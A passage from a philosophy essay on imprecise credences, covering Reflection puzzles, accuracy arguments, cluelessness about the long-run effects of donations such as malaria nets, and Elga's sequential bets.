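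Mark now knows that *p* is true if and only if the coin landed heads, so he must have the same attitude to both. He could narrow his credence in *p* to 0.5. But he would have done the same if "not *p*" had come up, so by Reflection he should have started at 0.5. Or he could widen his credence in heads to the whole range. He would also have done this if "not *p*" had come up, so by Reflection he should have had no view about heads before the toss, although he knew that the coin was fair. White finds this absurd and concludes that Mark's credence in *p* should have been precise from the start.

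The puzzle arises even without sets of probability functions. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern drop numerical credences and assume only that people can be at least as confident in one thing as in another. Their example uses a fair coin and a second coin that is black on one side and grey on the other. You know nothing about the second coin's bias, so you make no comparison between black and grey, but you are equally confident of heads and tails. Then you learn either that the fair coin landed heads if and only if the second landed black, or that it landed heads if and only if the second landed grey. Eva and Stern use a few weak principles about comparing and updating to show that, in either case, you lose your opinion about how heads compares with tails. So the problem arises for anyone who distinguishes equal confidence from having no clue, and the detective case depends on that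 distinction.

### Does Reflection need the whole representor?

James Joyce accepts that Mark's credence in heads should widen but denies that this breaks Reflection, because the two states Mark could end up in are different. If "*p*" comes up, the functions that were confident of *p* become confident of heads, and if "not *p*" comes up, they become confident of tails. The last two columns of the table above show the same kind of exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* supports Joyce, warning that a range for one proposition leaves out information about what you believe.

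Topey replies that differences like these don't normally matter. Suppose Mark can't remember who came to his birthday party. His credence is 0.3 that Amanda was there and 0.7 for each of Becky and Carl. A friend promises to tell him tomorrow either that Amanda and Becky were both there or both absent, or the same about Amanda and Carl. On Topey's figures, Mark's credence that Amanda was there will be 0.5 whichever he hears, so it should be 0.5 now. The exact figure depends on how the friend picks which fact to reveal, but the argument doesn't depend on that figure. Mark's two possible future states differ, since one links Amanda to Becky and the other links her to Carl, yet Reflection still applies.

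Restricting Reflection to cases where you know your whole future representor would make it almost useless. Every function in the detective's representor tomorrow will be certain about who is in Cell 1, so a detective who knew that representor today would already know who is in the cell. Schoenfield similarly objects that we constantly defer to experts without knowing their whole representors.

But deference doesn't require that knowledge if Reflection applies to each function separately. Suppose you know that tomorrow's range will lie between 0.8 and 1 whatever you learn. Then each function's expected credence also lies between 0.8 and 1, and so must today's range. This gives the right result in Schoenfield's example, where a technician tells a doctor that reading the test results will make the doctor very confident that a patient has a certain disease. The doctor should become confident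 now and start treatment. By the same rule, today's credence in the cell case must lie between 0.412 and 0.612, and 0.512 does.

This rule doesn't require you to copy tomorrow's lack of a view, and that seems right, because the functions that will give Cell 1 a low probability if Smith is in it are the same ones that will give it a high probability if Jones is. Molinari (2023) also argues in *Trust the Evidence* that rational people with imprecise credences defer to their better-informed selves, and proposes two principles for how they do so.

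### Schoenfield's solution

Schoenfield solves the puzzle differently, by separating what the evidence supports from what you ought to believe. The evidence supports the attitudes that a thinker with perfect cognitive capacities would base on it. Such a thinker would know whether the millionth digit of pi is even, because any evidence entails the answer. But someone who hasn't worked it out ought to suspend judgement.

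She then holds that the evidence always supports precise credences, but that limited thinkers shouldn't always have them. What we ought to believe depends on which principles would help us reach the truth if we tried to follow them, and trying to work out an exact credence from the detective's file might not help. Reflection applies only to future attitudes that the evidence supports. The detective knows that tomorrow's attitude to Cell 1 will be imprecise and that the evidence therefore won't support it, so Reflection doesn't require the detective to adopt it today.

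This also explains how someone with more information can be a worse guide. Today the detective weighs only a coin toss and one witness, but once there are names on the cells, all the evidence in the file matters. Schoenfield imagines Alice, who always has the attitudes that the evidence supports. If Alice's credence in Smith's guilt was 0.55 before the witness spoke, her credence that the culprit is in Cell 1 is 0.512 today and will be 0.562 or 0.462 tomorrow, depending on whether Smith is in it. Learning that the detective will have no clue tomorrow gives her no reason to change her credence today, because that will be true whoever is in the cell.

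Joyce and Isaac Levi would object to Alice's precision. Joyce holds that imprecise credences are the proper response to unspecific evidence, not just a concession to human psychology. Levi says that "even superhumans" shouldn't always have precise credences. If they are right, Alice's credences may be no more precise than the detective's, and Schoenfield can't dismiss tomorrow's attitude just because it is imprecise.

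Schoenfield answers that the evidence in the usual examples is complicated rather than missing. If someone asks you how many men in Bulgaria stand on their heads on an average Sunday, you know plenty that bears on the answer, including something about Bulgaria's population and the popularity of yoga. For a case of scant evidence, she imagines someone who comes into existence looking at a picture of an elephant and wonders whether there are at least seventeen creatures like it. Some defenders of imprecision would let this credence cover everything from 0 to 1. But a perfectly rational thinker should surely be more confident that there are at least seventeen four-legged creatures, so the two credences need some structure, such as ranges of 0.2–0.3 for elephants and 0.4–0.5 for four-legged creatures. Schoenfield finds these ranges almost as strange as exact numbers. She adds that more than one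 precise credence may be perfectly rational on the same evidence.

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, makes a similar point about arbitrariness. Evidence that doesn't favour one exact number over its neighbours doesn't favour a range that ends at 0.8 over one that ends at 0.80001 either. Carr proposes that when evidence is unclear, we should be uncertain about which credences to have, which is compatible with having precise ones. This removes one reason to think that ideal thinkers must be imprecise, but it doesn't show that they must be precise, as Schoenfield's solution requires. Applying Reflection to each function separately works on either view of Alice, so it seems the safer answer to the puzzle.

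### Whether imprecision could be more accurate

If the aim of belief is accuracy, perhaps accuracy can decide whether to have imprecise credences. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, argues that accuracy can never require them in the standard cases. Suppose you know only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Joyce's view requires a credence that covers that whole range.

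Take any way of scoring accuracy from 0 to 1, and suppose your imprecise state scores *r* if the coin lands heads. As a precise credence in heads goes from 0 to 1, its score on heads moves continuously from 0 to 1, so some precise credence also scores *r* on heads. If the two states scored differently on tails, one would *dominate* the other, meaning it would be more accurate in one case and no less accurate in the other. Schoenfield assumes that this can't happen, because rationality could hardly require a dominated state. So the two must also tie on tails, and accuracy gives you no reason to choose the imprecise state.

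She has a second proof for people who think the accuracy of an imprecise state isn't a single number. It assumes that accuracy depends only on your credences and on what is true. A range centred on 0.5 is then just as accurate on heads as on tails, and so is a precise 0.5. If either state were more accurate than the other on heads, it would be more accurate on tails too, and so would dominate the other. So neither is ever more accurate than the other.

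The second result is also a problem for precise credences. If a wide range is never less accurate than 0.5, accuracy can't explain why you must have a credence of 0.5 in heads when you know that the coin is fair. Schoenfield concludes that people who base all of rationality on accuracy and want to keep that requirement should deny that these imprecise states are permissible. She still doubts that complex evidence requires an exact number, and suggests that it may sometimes be indeterminate what your attitude is.

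The detective's range of 0.4 to 0.6 is centred on 0.5, so on these assumptions a precise 0.5 would do just as well for accuracy. But the detective's credence would then depend on when the evidence arrived. A detective who adopts 0.5 after hearing 68 witnesses moves to 0.512 after hearing the 69th, while one who hears all 69 at once and follows the same policy ends up at 0.5. Schoenfield's argument about timing rules out different credences for detectives with the same evidence.

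### Changing your mind without new evidence

If accuracy favours neither precise nor imprecise states, you might be able to move between them at will. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield describe Delia, whose credence in intelligent life on other planets is 0.1, as her evidence supports, but who would enjoy believing in it. On one natural way of scoring imprecise states, she loses no accuracy by widening her credence to the whole range from 0 to 1, or by then narrowing it to 0.9. But it is plainly irrational for her to take both steps.

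To block the first step, Builes and colleagues judge credences by the guesses they permit. You may guess an answer unless you are more confident in another one. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow is 0.4, and you have to guess either that it will rain or that a fair coin will land heads. You must guess heads. If you widened your credence in rain to 0.3–0.7, you could guess rain, which you now consider the worse guess. In general, widening a precise credence adds guesses that you now think are less likely to be true than the alternative and removes none, so you shouldn't do it without new evidence.

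Narrowing a range only removes guesses from it. A person with a range doesn't judge that they would do better by keeping it, because the precise function they would move to is already in their representor and, according to that function, staying imprecise has no advantage. So they may narrow it. The detective may settle on 0.55 overnight with nothing new in the file, but can't go back to having no clue in the morning.

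## A donation whose long-run effects cannot be weighed

Someone who wants to do good can be as stuck as the detective, because the effects of an act continue far beyond what anyone can foresee. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves starts with a small example. You stop to help an old lady across the road. This does her a little good, but it also delays both of you, and the people you pass, by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child and its descendants do is then a consequence of your stopping.

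These effects are unlikely to cancel out. Greaves compares them to a random walk, where each step is equally likely to go up or down. The average distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, and after 10,000 steps of size 1 it is about 80. If helping the old lady is worth 1, the unforeseeable effects will almost certainly be larger, so you can't be much more than 50% confident that history will go better because you helped.

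Greaves thinks you should help anyway, because choices should depend on expected value. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. Suppose a dictator counts as −1 billion, and you give each story a probability of one in a million. The first story lowers the expected value of helping, relative to walking past, by 1,000, and the second raises it by the same amount. The unforeseeable effects therefore add up to zero on every probability function you might reasonably have, and the small sure benefit makes helping the better choice, just as the $20 settles the choice for prospectists in the closed-boxes case. Greaves calls cases like this *simple cluelessness*.

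This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference: if you have no more reason to believe one thing than another, you should be equally confident of both. James Lenman, who raised the problem of cluelessness in 2000, rejects the principle, as many philosophers do, because it gives conflicting answers. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf. Your credence that it is red should apparently be 1/2, because it is either red or not, but also 1/5, because it is red, green, blue, yellow or some other colour. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted principle. Medical researchers need some such assumption about what to believe before a trial's results come in. The two stories about the dictator also match in every detail, unlike "red" and "not red".

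### Malaria nets

Greaves's second example comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with the money and time they give. They often donate to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. In slides on the same subject, Greaves assumes that $3,000 saves one young child's life, or about $50 per healthy year of life.

Saving children also affects how many people there will be. Some people have good arguments that the world is overpopulated, and others have good arguments that it is underpopulated. Foreign donors who pay for health services may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide them. These considerations don't come in matching pairs like the stories about the dictator. Greaves says that a choice involves *complex cluelessness* when:

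1. there are some reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be substantially better than the other's;
2. there are also some reasons to think that they would tend to be substantially worse;
3. it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

She suggests that the donor has imprecise credences, and that the probability functions in the donor's representor disagree about which act has the higher expected value. Suppose the direct benefit of the nets is 10, keeping the money counts as 0, and the functions put the expected value of the long-run effects anywhere from −100 to +80.

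| | Long-run effects | Total value of giving | Total with one more unit of sure benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most pessimistic function | −100 | −90 | −89 |
| Most optimistic function | +80 | +90 | +91 |

The extra unit doesn't settle the choice, because only a bonus above 90 would make giving better on every function. Greaves doesn't discuss bonuses, but insensitivity to mild sweetening follows from her account whenever giving is worse by more than the bonus on the most pessimistic function. The donor lacks a preference for a different reason than in the choice of holidays. They may know exactly how good every possible future would be, and lack a preference only because they don't know how likely each one is.

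### The old lady's grandchildren

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (Yim 2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails. The old lady might tell her grandchildren about you to encourage them to help others, and children who hear such stories may grow up more charitable and become effective altruists. Helping her would then involve all the uncertainty of donating the nets.

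Yim's story has no equally plausible counterpart in which children become generous because a stranger walked past their grandmother, so the road case isn't as simple as Greaves takes it to be. But this only means that one act can have both kinds of effect. The effects on who is conceived still cancel out on every function, so the choice depends on how large the other effects are. With a direct benefit of 1, helping is better on every function if those effects range from −0.5 to +2, but not if they range from −5 to +5. The wider range is hard to rule out if tiny changes to the far future matter enormously, so Yim is probably right that cluelessness is more of a problem than Greaves believes.

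### Three rules for the donor

The instruction to maximise expected value doesn't tell the donor what to do, because the answer depends on the function. Greaves considers three replacements:

- *Liberal*: an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function.
- *Restrictive*: an act is permissible only if no alternative has a higher expected value on any function.
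- *Supervaluational*: an act is determinately permissible if it has the highest expected value on every function, and determinately impermissible if it has the highest on none. Otherwise it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible.

The liberal rule permits the donor to give the money or keep it. The restrictive rule makes both wrong. The supervaluational rule gives no determinate answer for either.

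Greaves words the supervaluational rule differently in her manuscript, where an act is determinately permissible if no alternative is better on *all* functions. "All" looks like a slip for "any", because the rule as written is the liberal rule's test and would leave nothing indeterminate in a choice between two acts. Her slides have the consistent version.

### One more straw for Buridan's ass

Many people drawn to effective altruism give less, or nothing, because they fear that their gifts might do no good or even cause harm. Greaves doubts that the liberal rule can explain their discomfort. It permits both options, but both are also permissible for Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good bales of hay, and most people who face an exact tie simply pick one without worrying. She thinks the restrictive rule explains the discomfort little better, since people for whom every option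 is equally forbidden might as well pick one too. She finds the supervaluational rule more promising, because the donor wants to do what is permissible and there is no settled fact about what that is.

But a small bonus shows that the donor and the ass are in different positions, even on the liberal rule:

| | The donor, with or without one more unit | The ass, with equal bales | The ass, with one more straw in one bale |
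|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | may give or keep the money | may take either | must take the larger bale |
| Restrictive | neither is permissible | may take either | must take the larger bale |
| Supervaluational | indeterminate | may take either | must take the larger bale |

Greaves could reply that the donor is uncomfortable about the actual choice, which doesn't include a bonus. But the wide disagreement between reasonable functions that makes the donor insensitive to the bonus is also a good reason for discomfort. The donor knows that giving is better than keeping the money by 90 on one reasonable function and worse by 90 on another, whereas the ass loses nothing by taking either bale. In her slides, Greaves considers whether people who must arbitrarily settle on a precise credence are uncomfortable because so much depends on the choice. A supporter of the liberal rule can explain the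 donor's discomfort in the same way.

It's also unclear whether a rule for choosing needs to explain the discomfort. Greaves points out that choosing a job, having children and giving up caffeine also meet her three conditions, and most people accept that such decisions are partly arbitrary. She suggests that either would-be donors worry too much or their discomfort has some other source.

### Refusing two bets that guarantee $5

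The liberal rule has a more serious problem when choices come one after another. Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines that you will be offered two bets in quick succession on, say, whether it will rain tomorrow. With bet A you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't. Bet B is the reverse. You know that both offers are coming and that your beliefs won't change in between. Accepting both bets guarantees you $5, so it seems irrational to refuse both.

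If your credence in rain is *p*, bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars on average and bet B is worth 25*p* − 10. Bet A is worth taking if *p* is below 0.6, and bet B if *p* is above 0.4, so anyone with a precise credence has a reason to accept at least one. But if your credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. The liberal rule then lets you refuse each bet, so you can end up with nothing.

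Elga considers several ways to forbid this. One is to value every bet at the midpoint of your range, 0.45. But then you would have to be willing to pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and evidence too unspecific for an exact credence is surely too unspecific for an exact price. Another is to say that refusing bet A narrows your credence to 0.6–0.8, so that you would then want bet B. By the same logic, putting on a rain poncho would make you confident of rain, although your choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

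You could also leave your beliefs alone and plan to accept bet B if you refuse bet A. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. Once she has refused bet A, she stands to win or lose exactly what she would if bet B were the only offer. She could refuse bet B in that case, so he thinks she may also refuse it after refusing bet A. He concludes that perfectly rational people always have precise credences.

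Isaac Levi accepted that refusing both bets can be rational. Others have looked for a rule that forbids it, and Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument does not work against one such rule: choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If you accept bet A, this rule requires you to accept bet B too, because a sure $5 is better than a lowest expected value of −$5. If you refuse bet A, it requires you to refuse bet B as well, leaving you with nothing. Foreseeing this, you accept both. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule against Elga's original objection. However, Elga notes that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. It also gives each option a single number, so nobody who follows it can be insensitive to mild sweetening. It would require the donor to keep the money,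 since the lowest expected value of giving is −90.

Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if imprecise credence is a form of vagueness. The supervaluational rule may show why. On every function, at least one of the bets is worth taking, so it is determinately true that you should take at least one, even though it is indeterminate for each bet whether you should take it. This explains what is wrong with refusing both bets, but doesn't settle whether to take bet B after refusing bet A.

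A supporter of the liberal rule can also apply it to whole plans. Before the first offer, you can see that accepting both bets is better than refusing both by $5 on every function, so the rule forbids the plan of refusing both and permits the other three. If you don't trust yourself to follow a plan, you can accept bet A now, because then you can't end up refusing both. Sally's case doesn't count against this advice, since whether another bet is coming does affect how much money she can make. Elga can still object that nothing stops her from refusing bet B once she has refused bet A. The trades that take someone from A+ to B to A have the same weakness, and foresight is the best protection in both cases.

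### Nets or a day with Batman

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) applies the liberal rule, which he calls "maximality", to a choice that effective altruists find easy, between donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation and donating to the Against Malaria Foundation. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to critically ill children, such as being Batman's sidekick for a day, at an average cost of about $7,500. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for less than $4,500.

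Mogensen replies that saving a life is better than granting a wish only if all else is equal. The evidence is mixed on whether saving children raises or lowers the population, because parents may have fewer children when more of them survive. A larger population puts more strain on the environment but may also produce more inventions. Both could affect the risk of human extinction, and Mogensen cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. He thinks that with so much at stake, Make-A-Wish will have the higher expected value on some reasonable probability function, so someone who wants only to do the most good need not prefer the nets. He admits that he can't prove this and is inclined to believe that the usual ranking is right.

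*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that no sharp line separates plausible from implausible functions, so the verdict may depend on an arbitrary decision to include an extreme one. How much this matters depends on how far behind the nets are on the most pessimistic function. If they are behind by 1, a slightly narrower set or a bonus of 2 would settle the choice, but if they are behind by 90, the set would have to be much narrower.

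More options can also change the verdict. Suppose a family planning programme has the same direct benefit as the nets, 10, and exactly the opposite long-run effects:

| | A larger population is bad | A larger population is good |
|---|---|---|
| Nets | −90 | +90 |
| Family planning | +110 | −70 |
| Make-A-Wish | +1 | +1 |

No alternative beats Make-A-Wish on both functions, so maximality permits it. But it isn't the best option on either function, and Mogensen discusses another rule that forbids it for that reason. (He calls this one "liberal", and so do Greaves's slides. In a choice between two options it agrees with maximality.)

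The donor could also split the money equally between nets and family planning. That would be worth 10 on both functions, so even maximality would then forbid Make-A-Wish. Like Elga's bets, each gift is risky by itself, but together they guarantee a benefit. This works only if the long-run effects offset each other, and Mogensen leaves open whether any family planning programme is understood well enough to rely on that.

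### Six thousand more signatures

More recent work on cluelessness uses sweetening explicitly. In a series of essays on acting without being aware of all the possible consequences, Anthony DiGiovanni asks whether a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe for humanity less likely. Suppose you have no clue, though you give some weight to an open letter in favour of a pause with nearly 34,000 signatures. If the number then rises to 40,000, that is evidence that a pause would help, but DiGiovanni thinks you should still have no clue. He uses the example to illustrate what follows from imprecise credences, not to argue for having them.

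DiGiovanni also uses the test in *Permissive epistemology doesn’t imply precise credences / completeness / non-cluelessness*, which is about people who think that rationality permits any coherent set of beliefs. They may find that they are insensitive to mild sweetening, even though their view might seem to imply that they should just pick a precise credence. DiGiovanni concludes that precise credences aren't the default even on a permissive view.

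People with precise credences can hesitate over such questions too. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, explains complex cluelessness as having fragile credences, which further thought or evidence could easily shift. Someone with such credences might always have a best guess about the pause, but a few minutes' thought might move it more than 6,000 signatures would.

A fragile best guess makes the sweetening test harder to use. If a person's guess moves up and down by ten percentage points as they think, evidence that shifts it by one point will often not change which side they favour, even though they have no gap. It may help to ask them whether ignoring the bonus would be a mistake when everything else seems balanced. Someone with a fragile best guess should say yes, and someone with a gap should say no.
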